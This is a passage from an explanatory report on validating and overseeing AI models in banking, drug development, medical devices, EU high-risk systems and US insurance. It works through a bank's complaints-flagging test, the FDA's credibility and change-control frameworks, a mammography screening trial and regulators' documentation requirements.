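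| Vendor evidence: enough to judge a product the bank did not build | The model report and any certificates | Logs, data and a contractual right to ask for them |

The model report helps most with developer testing. If the vendor has documented its settings, graders and number of runs, the validator needn't repeat the vendor's tests of general reading ability. The report helps least with outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened later, because the vendor's tests compare them with an answer key written in advance. For a loan, the outcome is repayment or default. For a complaint, the closest equivalent is whether the specialist team, after investigating, agreed that the case belonged with it. The bank can fill this gap without the vendor because it has years of such decisions in its own records.

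It can't do the same for conceptual soundness or vendor evidence. The validator should ask for test logs and notice of new versions before the bank signs the contract, because that is when the bank has the most bargaining power.

*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written by several employees of the US bank Wells Fargo, sorts the tests a validator might run under conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. The paper predates the agencies' replacement of the 2011 guidance, but the new guidance has the same three parts. For conceptual soundness, validators review research on the underlying model, question the choice of prompt and settings, and check whether a simpler method would work. For outcomes analysis, they reword inputs without changing the meaning, search for groups of inputs on which the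 model performs badly, and look for invented facts. The paper contains no test results, so it is not evidence that the tests catch the errors that matter.

### General tests and a named use

The vendor's report gives scores for mathematics, coding, science questions and refusals of dangerous requests. None of these scores measures how often the model would miss a polite letter from a customer whose savings have disappeared.

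Research on safeguards suggests that such gaps can be large. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the content risks that matter to investment firms, brokers and their technology suppliers. The team, mostly from the financial data company Bloomberg, collected examples through red-teaming and used them to test existing open-source guardrails, which are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The guardrails failed to detect most of the risks.

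General safety rules and financial rules set different requirements. A general benchmark from the industry group MLCommons allows specialised financial advice if the model adds a disclaimer, but a disclaimer would not release a US investment adviser from the duty to serve the client's best interest. The study leaves out consumer finance, so it is only indirect evidence about complaints. It is still a good reason not to include a vendor's general safety score in the validation file as if it covered the bank's use.

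### Text outputs and numerical estimates

A validator can compare a credit-scoring model's prediction, such as a 6% chance of default, directly with the share of borrowers who default. A language model produces text, which somebody has to grade before the validator can count the results.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), quantitative analysts at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, show how much can depend on that step in an experiment reported in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*. They gave a small Google model the details of one borrower, who earned €60,000 a year, paid €24,000 a year on debts and had missed no payments. The rules they supplied classed debt payments between 30% and 50% of income as medium risk, so the right answer, at 40%, was medium. They worded the question in five ways and asked each version 100 times at each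 of three temperatures.

The answers depended strongly on the wording of the question. Asking the model to review its figures did not help, and sometimes made the answers worse. When the model was wrong, it put the borrower in the high-risk category. One version of the question asked for the classification first and an explanation on the next line. In some replies, the model opened with "High risk", worked through the arithmetic, and then corrected its answer to medium. Those replies were wrong when only the first line was scored, but every reply to that version was right when the whole reply was scored.

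A person reading the whole reply would reach the right decision, but software that reads only the first line would treat the borrower as high risk. The validator therefore has to score whatever part of the reply the bank's systems will act on. The experiment used one borrower and one small model, so it can't show how common such errors are. But a bank can easily repeat it with its own prompts, without access to the model's internals.

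Garcia-Lorite and Merino treat each answer as a random draw and compare whole distributions of answers. Their simplest measure, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each possible answer:

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The total variation distance between two distributions of answers is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. If the complaints model flagged a particular complaint in 90 of 100 runs in January and in 60 of 100 in March, the distance would be 0.3. The measure detects a change in behaviour but doesn't show whether the new behaviour is better. Pooling the answers to many complaints hides changes that cancel out, so a bank should compare the answers complaint by complaint.

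The same approach can measure how well an instruction works. The two researchers asked the model to name the best album ever, and at the middle temperature it named *The Dark Side of the Moon* 88% of the time. When they told it they disliked that album, the share fell to 4%, a relative reduction of about 95%. Saying they disliked Pink Floyd, the band that made the album, had a smaller effect. A bank could test an instruction such as "never promise compensation" in the same way, and should expect that it may work most of the time but not always.

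### Public harm and financial loss

The safety evaluations in a frontier developer's model report mostly concern harm to the public, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, while model risk in the bank guidance is financial. A missed complaint doesn't fit well into either category. It may hurt one customer badly, for example if a fraudster is still emptying her account, but the bank loses money only if it later has to pay compensation or a fine.

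A validator who counted only the bank's losses might accept a model that missed complaints about small sums, and many of those complaints come from people with little money. The purpose entry in the file should therefore list harm to customers as well as losses to the bank. The OCC's framework for examiners is more helpful here than the April guidance. According to Morrison Foerster, the factors a bank might use to classify an AI system include its effect on customers, whether a decision can be reversed, and the financial impact.

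### Unseen training and fast version changes

Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to check the integrity of a large language model's training data because there is so much of it. The complaints validator cannot see the data at all. To avoid contamination, she tests the model on unpublished complaints from the bank's own files, which works as long as the vendor has never trained on the bank's data. She also has to look for bias in the results rather than in the training data.

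Version changes are harder to handle. A bank may use one credit score for years, but a vendor can replace a language model within months. If validation takes three months and a version lasts six, the bank spends half of each version's life without a finished validation, so it needs a test it can repeat in days. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also advise checking that the model gives the same outputs in the bank's live system as it did in development, since outputs can differ even with the same prompt and settings.

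### The complaints test

The validator draws 1,000 of last year's complaints at random. Specialists label them without seeing the model's answers, and decide that 100 need escalation.

| | Model flags | Model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs escalation | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Does not need escalation | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 137 | 863 | 1,000 |

The model classifies 947 of the 1,000 complaints correctly, or 94.7%. This figure is almost useless because a model that never flagged anything would score 90%. The validator also runs the bank's old keyword filter, which catches 70 of the 100 complaints that should be flagged and wrongly flags 160 of the other 900. The language model is clearly better, which partly justifies its extra complexity.

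The bank requires the model to catch at least 90% of the complaints that need escalation. In the test, it caught 92 of 100. The 95% interval is about 85% to 96% by Wilson's method, which works well for proportions near 100%. The point estimate therefore meets the requirement, but the interval extends below it. A model with a true catch rate of 88% would still catch 92 or more in such a test about 14% of the time. The model would have needed to catch 96 for the lower bound to reach 90%.

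The bank's policy doesn't specify whether the point estimate or the lower bound has to pass. The head of complaints prefers the point estimate because the new system would save her staff time. The validator insists on the lower bound because a missed complaint can do serious harm, and the bank's risk committee backs the validator. The policy should have specified which one to use before anyone saw a result.

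*EnterpriseVal* (2026) describes a pilot with a similar gap at an unnamed bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. The bank's innovation team tried a new evaluation framework on three tasks: assessing internal controls, drafting parts of credit memos and rewriting procedures. The team did not record sample sizes, confidence intervals or how far the human graders agreed. For illustration, the results table for credit memos applies the pass marks to point estimates. The paper labels these omissions clearly, but readers can't tell from it which results would hold up in a larger sample.

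The validator then reads the eight complaints that the model missed. Five had arrived as scanned letters, although only 20 of the 100 complaints that needed escalation were letters. The model therefore caught 15 of 20 letters (75%) and 77 of 80 online complaints (96%). The interval for letters, 53% to 89%, is entirely below the requirement. Scanning errors are the likely cause. If older customers are more likely to write letters, approving the model for every complaint would give them worse service.

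Splitting the results after seeing them is risky because some group will usually look bad by chance. The validator can still exclude the letters as a precaution, but she should not rely on the 96% for online complaints without testing new ones, because she got that figure by removing the worst group. Its lower bound, 89.5%, also falls just short of the requirement.

The bank receives about 1,500 complaints online each month, and about 150 of them need escalation. Staff eventually read every complaint, so two months will supply about 300 new cases that need escalation. The validator calculates the pass mark beforehand. If the model misses no more than 19 of the 300, the lower bound on its catch rate will be above 90%. A model with a true catch rate of 96% has about a 98% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 90% has about a 2% chance. Until the results are in, she approves the model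 on the following terms.

| Entry | Text in the validation file |
|---|---|
| Use limits | Version 4.2, with the bank's prompt of 1 December, may move an English-language online complaint up the queue. It may not close, delay or answer a complaint. Scanned letters and complaints in other languages go straight to staff. This approval expires on 31 March 2027 |
| Human review | Staff read flagged complaints the same day and all others within three working days, as they do now. Each month a second reader, who cannot see the flags or the first decision, relabels 100 complaints chosen at random |
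| Monitoring | The complaints manager counts missed escalations every month. After 12 in a month, or one that led to serious harm, the bank stops using the flags until the validator has found the cause. The bank also reruns the original 1,000 complaints each week. If more than 20 flags change, it treats the model as a new version |
| Re-approval | If the model misses 19 or fewer of the next 300 online cases, staff may leave unflagged complaints for up to ten working days. After any change to the model, the prompt or the use, the three-day limit returns until the model has passed again on 300 new cases |

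If the model catches 96% of escalations, it would reach the alarm threshold of 12 misses in a month by chance about once in five years. If the catch rate fell to 90%, the alarm would have an 83% chance of going off each month. The limit of 20 changed flags allows for ordinary variation between runs. When the validator reran the 1,000 complaints under the same conditions, six flags changed.

The vendor refuses to describe its training data, so the file records conceptual soundness as "not established". The vendor does agree to give 30 days' notice of a new version and to keep the old one available for 90 days afterwards. If the old version weren't kept available, the model might change halfway through the two-month test.

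The human review entry covers unflagged complaints because they include every case the model missed. Staff who checked only the 137 flagged complaints in the first test would have found the 45 false alarms and none of the eight misses. A study of sanctions checks supports this. Banks compare customers' names with lists of sanctioned people, and staff must clear many false alerts. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), by a bank employee writing in a personal capacity, tested language models that a bank can run on its own computers. The models sent far fewer alerts to second-level reviewers than a simple rule applying the same policy, but they let through about 2% of the listed people whom the rule escalated. The study concludes that people should review the alerts a model dismisses, not the ones it escalates.

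### The control framework linked to the US Treasury

The validator had to invent most of these entries herself. A shared set of controls would have saved her some work, and one appeared in February 2026. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* announced the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework and a lexicon of common terms. A committee of financial regulators and an industry council developed both. The framework adapts NIST's general AI risk framework to finance, and the Treasury presents it as a practical resource for institutions of any size.

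The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework contains 230 control objectives, according to KPMG, which says they are meant to put existing standards in context, not replace them. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes a description of the framework as "industry-led", with more than 100 financial institutions taking part. The areas covered include validation, monitoring, suppliers and consumer protection. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* reports that many of the controls correspond to specific system behaviours, named owners and evidence that should withstand an audit.

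This makes the framework a good source for what a model report leaves out, especially who is responsible and what to ask a vendor. KPMG's references include NIST's profile for generative AI, so a bank can reasonably apply the framework to language models. But a control objective describes what a bank should achieve, and the bank still has to decide whether catching 92 complaints out of 100 is good enough. The references also include the 2011 guidance on model risk, which the agencies withdrew two months after the framework came out. A bank that adopts the framework should check which of the framework's controls depend on that guidance.

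The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against its November framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). It would still be sensible for a bank to read the framework, because its examiners will have read it.

### Extending old practice, or false comfort

Some people in finance think banks already have most of the tools they need. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) concludes that many existing controls, including model risk management, operational risk management and ordinary software testing, still work for language models, "at least for the current stage". Similarly, the OCC tells examiners in its framework not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because it adds to risks that banks already manage, such as credit and compliance.

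The complaints case supports this view. The validator used a random sample, independent labels, a simple benchmark, a pass mark and an alarm limit, all methods familiar to someone who validates credit scores. The new difficulties, such as answers that vary between runs, required extra tests but no new theory.

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) argues that traditional model risk management struggles with the complexity, unpredictability and opacity of large models. A completed validation file can also give false confidence, because a validator can fill every heading just by pasting in material such as a vendor's benchmark scores under "developer testing" and a paragraph about the model's training under "conceptual soundness".

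The sanctions study's safety test was pre-registered, but the models passed it only because of an error in the data. In a bank's validation file, that test would have looked exemplary. Running the simple rule on the same data exposed the error. But comparing a model with a simpler one is also an old validation practice, so the example supports doing traditional validation thoroughly as much as it supports abandoning it.

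The sceptics have a stronger case when a task has no yes-or-no answer. Suppose the bank wants the same model to write replies to complaints. Many replies could be acceptable, so the result would depend heavily on the grader. The worst errors, such as admitting liability for a loss the bank did not cause, might be rare. If 1,000 test replies contained no such error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean between four and five such errors a month at this bank. Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge that nobody can test every way of wording a request. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think that explaining a generative model's behaviour as a whole may require a new concept of explanation.

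A bank can therefore extend existing practice to narrow tasks where it soon learns the right answer and can undo a mistake. Flagging complaints is such a task, because staff read every complaint within days. For these tasks, good outcomes analysis and tight limits on use can make up for not knowing how the vendor built the model. They can't make up for it where the bank would seldom learn that the model had been wrong, so in those cases an entry of "not established" under conceptual soundness should usually be enough to refuse approval. If the bank wants the model to write replies, it should open a new file, because the model's ability to spot a serious complaint is very little evidence that it can answer one.

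## Medical, insurance and EU product rules

Regulators of medicines, medical devices and high-risk AI require a company to show that its product works for a named purpose. Evidence gathered for one purpose may provide little support for another. The bank's validator would apply the same principle by opening a new file before letting the complaints model write replies.

### Seven steps for one question about one drug

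The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell. Orrick's *FDA Proposes Draft Guidance on Assessing the Credibility of AI Models* (2025) quotes the agency as reporting an "exponential increase" in the use of AI in drug development and in the evidence companies submit. In January 2025 the FDA published a draft framework for judging how far it can trust such evidence. The draft does not cover AI that only helps discover drugs, according to Mondaq's *FDA Publishes Its First Draft Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

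The framework depends on the context of use, which is the specific role and scope of a model in answering a particular question. Credibility means trust, backed by evidence, in the model's output for that context, so a model can't be credible in general.

Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* describes the framework as a seven-step process. Suppose a company is testing a drug that may damage the liver, and wants a language model to find liver injuries in participants' hospital notes. (The company and its figures are invented.)

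1. Define the question of interest. Which participants suffered a liver injury during the trial?
2. Define the context of use. The model reads hospital notes in English and flags possible injuries. A doctor reads the flagged notes, and nobody reads the rest.
3. Assess the model risk. This combines model influence, meaning how much the answer depends on the model and not on other evidence, with the consequences of a wrong decision. Both are high, because missed injuries could make a dangerous drug look safe.
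4. Plan how to establish credibility. The company describes the model, its data and the test. It will use the notes of 150 patients whose liver injuries specialists have confirmed, and the lower end of the 95% interval for the catch rate must be at least 90%.
5. Carry out the plan. The model catches 141 of the 150 injuries, or 94%.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan. The company replaced six illegible scans with other notes.
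7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use. The interval runs from about 89% to 97%, so it is not.

Under the draft, a company that fails at the last step can bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously, add controls, change the model, or narrow or abandon the context of use. The company in the example decides that doctors will also read the notes of anyone with an abnormal blood test. Blood tests would have picked up eight of the nine injuries the model missed, so the whole procedure would have caught 149 of 150, with an interval that starts at about 96%. The model still catches only 94% by itself, but that may now be good enough because its influence is lower. The company should confirm this on new cases, since it added the blood tests after seeing the first result.

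The FDA wants the evaluation effort to match the model risk but sets no general pass mark. This leaves companies unsure how much evidence will satisfy the agency, so in its draft guidance the agency encourages them to discuss their plans with it early. A fixed pass mark would be worse, because a 94% catch rate could be excellent for a model that helps doctors decide which notes to read first but unacceptable if the model decides which notes go unread.

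### A trial with and without AI

The drug company's test compares the model's flags with diagnoses that specialists have already made. A randomised trial can give stronger evidence, because it compares what happens to people with and without the AI. Gommers and colleagues published such a trial, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, in The Lancet in January 2026.

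About 106,000 women in Sweden took part. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard there. In the other, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists still decided which women to call back. The researchers followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These include cancers that the screening missed.

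| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were no more common with AI. In interim results, AI had also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's report on the trial.

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they could. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

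The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but most of it came from the 76 additional cancers that radiologists with AI found at screening. Only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. If the number of these interval cancers had stayed at 93, the share found at screening would still have risen to 78.4%. Many of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed until the next screening without AI, and a few might never have caused harm. Finding a tumour two years earlier can save a life, but measuring how often it did requires more screening rounds and eventually data on deaths.

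The trial tested a whole screening procedure, including how radiologists responded to the software, so it could answer these questions where a benchmark score could not. But it took time, and its scope was narrow. The women joined in 2021 and 2022, and the trial used one AI product with one make of mammography machine in one part of Sweden. A hospital that buys the software today will probably get a later version than the one tested.

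### Changes the FDA reviews in advance

A maker of medical devices in the US normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains its AI software every few months would have to apply almost constantly, so the FDA allows a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the maker can then make the planned changes without a new marketing application. The current edition of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

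Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises the plan in three parts. First, the maker describes the planned modifications. Second, it sets out how it will develop, validate and implement them, including the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update will reach users. Third, it assesses their impact by weighing the benefits and risks of each change and considering how the changes might affect one another.

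Suppose a company sells software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist to examine (all details are invented).

| Change | What the company does | New FDA review? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the software on recent images | Runs the old and new versions on 3,000 mammograms that its engineers have never seen. The new one must find more cancers in every age group, with no more false alarms | No, if it passes |
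| Accept images from another make of machine | Runs the same test on 1,000 images from that machine | No, if it passes |
| A retrained version does worse on women under 50 | Records the failure and keeps the old version | No, because the product stays the same |
| Allow slightly more false alarms | Asks to change the plan itself | Generally yes |
| Clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist | Applies for a new use that the plan does not cover | Yes |

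The first two changes keep the device within its intended use, as the scheme requires. The last may need no change to the code, but it would need the most new evidence, since nobody would be there to notice a missed cancer. The company also has to replace its test images from time to time, or it will gradually fit the software to them.

These plans are a good model for monitoring any AI system, but they work poorly for a device built on someone else's language model, because a plan has to describe specific changes. The device maker can describe its own retraining but not its supplier's future releases. The maker could keep using the old model for as long as the supplier offers it, and seek a new review before switching if the new model could significantly affect safety.

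### The EU's file for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires one file for each high-risk system, covering the evidence, planned changes and monitoring. There are two main kinds of high-risk system. The first kind has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications, scoring people's credit or pricing life and health insurance. The second kind is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party check under the product laws in Annex I, as many medical devices do.

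The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, and those for products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed both, mainly because the technical standards were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that follows these standards benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

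| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems already on the market are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A company that first sells a job-sorting product in November 2027 could keep selling the same design without ever writing the file. This spares companies from redoing old work, but also gives them a reason to launch early and delay improvements.

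The company that puts a system on the market, which the Act calls the provider, writes the technical documentation before the launch and keeps it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. They include:

- the intended purpose and the version
- the main design choices, including any model that someone else trained and how the provider used or modified it
- the origin of the data, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it
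- the test methods and measures, with test logs and with reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
- the expected accuracy, overall and for the particular groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used
- the arrangements for human oversight, the risk management system and the monitoring plan.

The provider must also explain why its performance measures suit the system. The file goes well beyond a typical model report, and beyond the requirements in the EU's code for general-purpose models, because every item relates to one purpose. It may also describe future changes. A change that the provider specified at the first assessment does not count as a substantial modification, so the system does not need a new assessment. This resembles the FDA's scheme, though the Act gives less detail on how to test each change.

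The main weakness is that often nobody outside the provider checks the file. For most of the listed uses, including job applications, the provider assesses its own system and keeps the file in case an authority asks for it. For many medical devices, by contrast, an independent body examines the file before the product goes on sale.

After launch, the provider must follow a post-market monitoring plan, collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies. The Commission had planned to require a standard form for this plan, but the July amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, so providers can fit the plan to their product. However, the guidance may arrive only three months before the first rules apply, which leaves very little time to arrange for customers to send back results. The provider of a system that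 sorts job applicants would also have no data on how the rejected applicants would have performed.

### The insurance regulators' questions

In the US, the states regulate insurance. Their regulators' association, the NAIC, has drafted an optional set of questions about AI that examiners can send to insurers. Hilton (2025), in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, described resistance from the industry, but twelve states began piloting the questions in March 2026, and the pilot was to run until the end of September. The NAIC now calls the document the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, and version 5.0 is in the papers of its *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). According to minutes from the NAIC committee above that group, the aim is to adopt a final text at the NAIC's fall meeting.

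The draft has four exhibits. An insurer first counts its AI systems and models by type and by area, such as claims or pricing. Depending on the answers, the examiner may then ask about the insurer's general controls, its high-risk models and the data behind them. For each high-risk model, the insurer gives the version number, purpose, limitations and date of the last test. It also discusses how it validated the model and monitors it.

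The list is sensible, but no field requires a number for accuracy. An insurer could answer the question about testing with a paragraph that contains no error rate or sample size, and the examiner would have to ask again. Insurers also set their own criteria for what counts as high-risk. The form works well enough for starting an examination, since examiners can add questions, but a completed form would be weak evidence that a model works.

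The changes made after the first months of the pilot are to the form and don't show how well insurers' models perform. The draft now includes an explicit request for an inventory of models, with generative and agentic models counted separately from older statistical ones. For each control, insurers also have to name the document and page that describe it, which makes a false or empty answer easier to spot.

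Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group in August that the answer he hears most consistently about controls is that a human is in the loop. He mostly hears this in conversation and has seen little documentation of it. He would like insurers to show an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. This is a good test of human review, because claims staff who have approved 5,000 AI summaries without correcting one are either using an extraordinarily accurate model or not reading the files.

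Connecticut, one of the pilot states, may also require insurers to have a way to halt unauthorised actions by AI (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

### What three companies could share

Suppose three companies build on the same general-purpose model: the drug company, a company that sells job-sorting software in the EU, and an insurer that uses the model to summarise claims. Each receives the same model report from the developer.

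All three can reuse the facts about the model, such as its version, the general description of its training and the developer's notice of changes. They can also use the list of known failures to guide their own tests. If the list includes skipping details in the middle of long documents, the drug company should test the model on long hospital notes, and the insurer should test it on long claims.

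Companies can only partly reuse the developer's tests of safeguards, because each company adds its own prompt, tools and filters. Imsirovic told the insurance regulators that a company can change the risk without changing the model, by giving the model more time, better tools or wider permissions, so approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment. General scores for reading or reasoning help a company choose which model to try first, but they cannot fill the parts of the file in the next table.

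| | Drug trial | Job applications | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did this participant suffer a liver injury? | Which applicants should a recruiter see first? | What does the claims handler need to know? |
| Serious error | A missed injury | Ranking strong applicants from one group too low | Leaving out a fact that would have changed the payment |
| Test material | Notes from patients with confirmed diagnoses | Past applications that recruiters assess without seeing the ranking | Closed claims, with summaries by experienced staff |
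| Later outcome | Diagnoses made during the trial | Performance of the people hired | Payments corrected after a complaint or an appeal |

Each company has to produce these entries, its pass marks and its arrangements for human review from scratch. This is expensive, and a small company might reasonably object to paying to test a model that the developer has already tested at length. Small firms can use a simplified form for the EU's technical documentation, and the FDA's principle of matching effort to risk would also help. If the insurer's staff read every claim in full anyway, a modest test of the summaries may be enough.

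The companies will also need things that no model report contains, such as individual test answers and access for their own testing. EU law now gives some of them a stronger claim to these. A supplier whose model becomes part of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider what information and technical access it will give, and the July amendment added fines for failing to do so. A different rule applies when someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. An employer who starts sorting job applications with a general chatbot, for instance, becomes the provider and has to write the file. The chatbot's developer must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The developer could do this with one sentence in its terms of use, and the employer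 would still have all the provider's duties but get almost none of the evidence needed to meet them.

Reuse also spreads mistakes. If the developer has wrongly reported that the model handles scanned documents well, all three companies may leave scans out of their tests. Imsirovic warned insurers that a weakness at one provider can likewise affect many of them at once, while each sees only its own dependence. Each company should therefore repeat at least a few of the developer's tests, starting with those that cover the failures most harmful in its own use.
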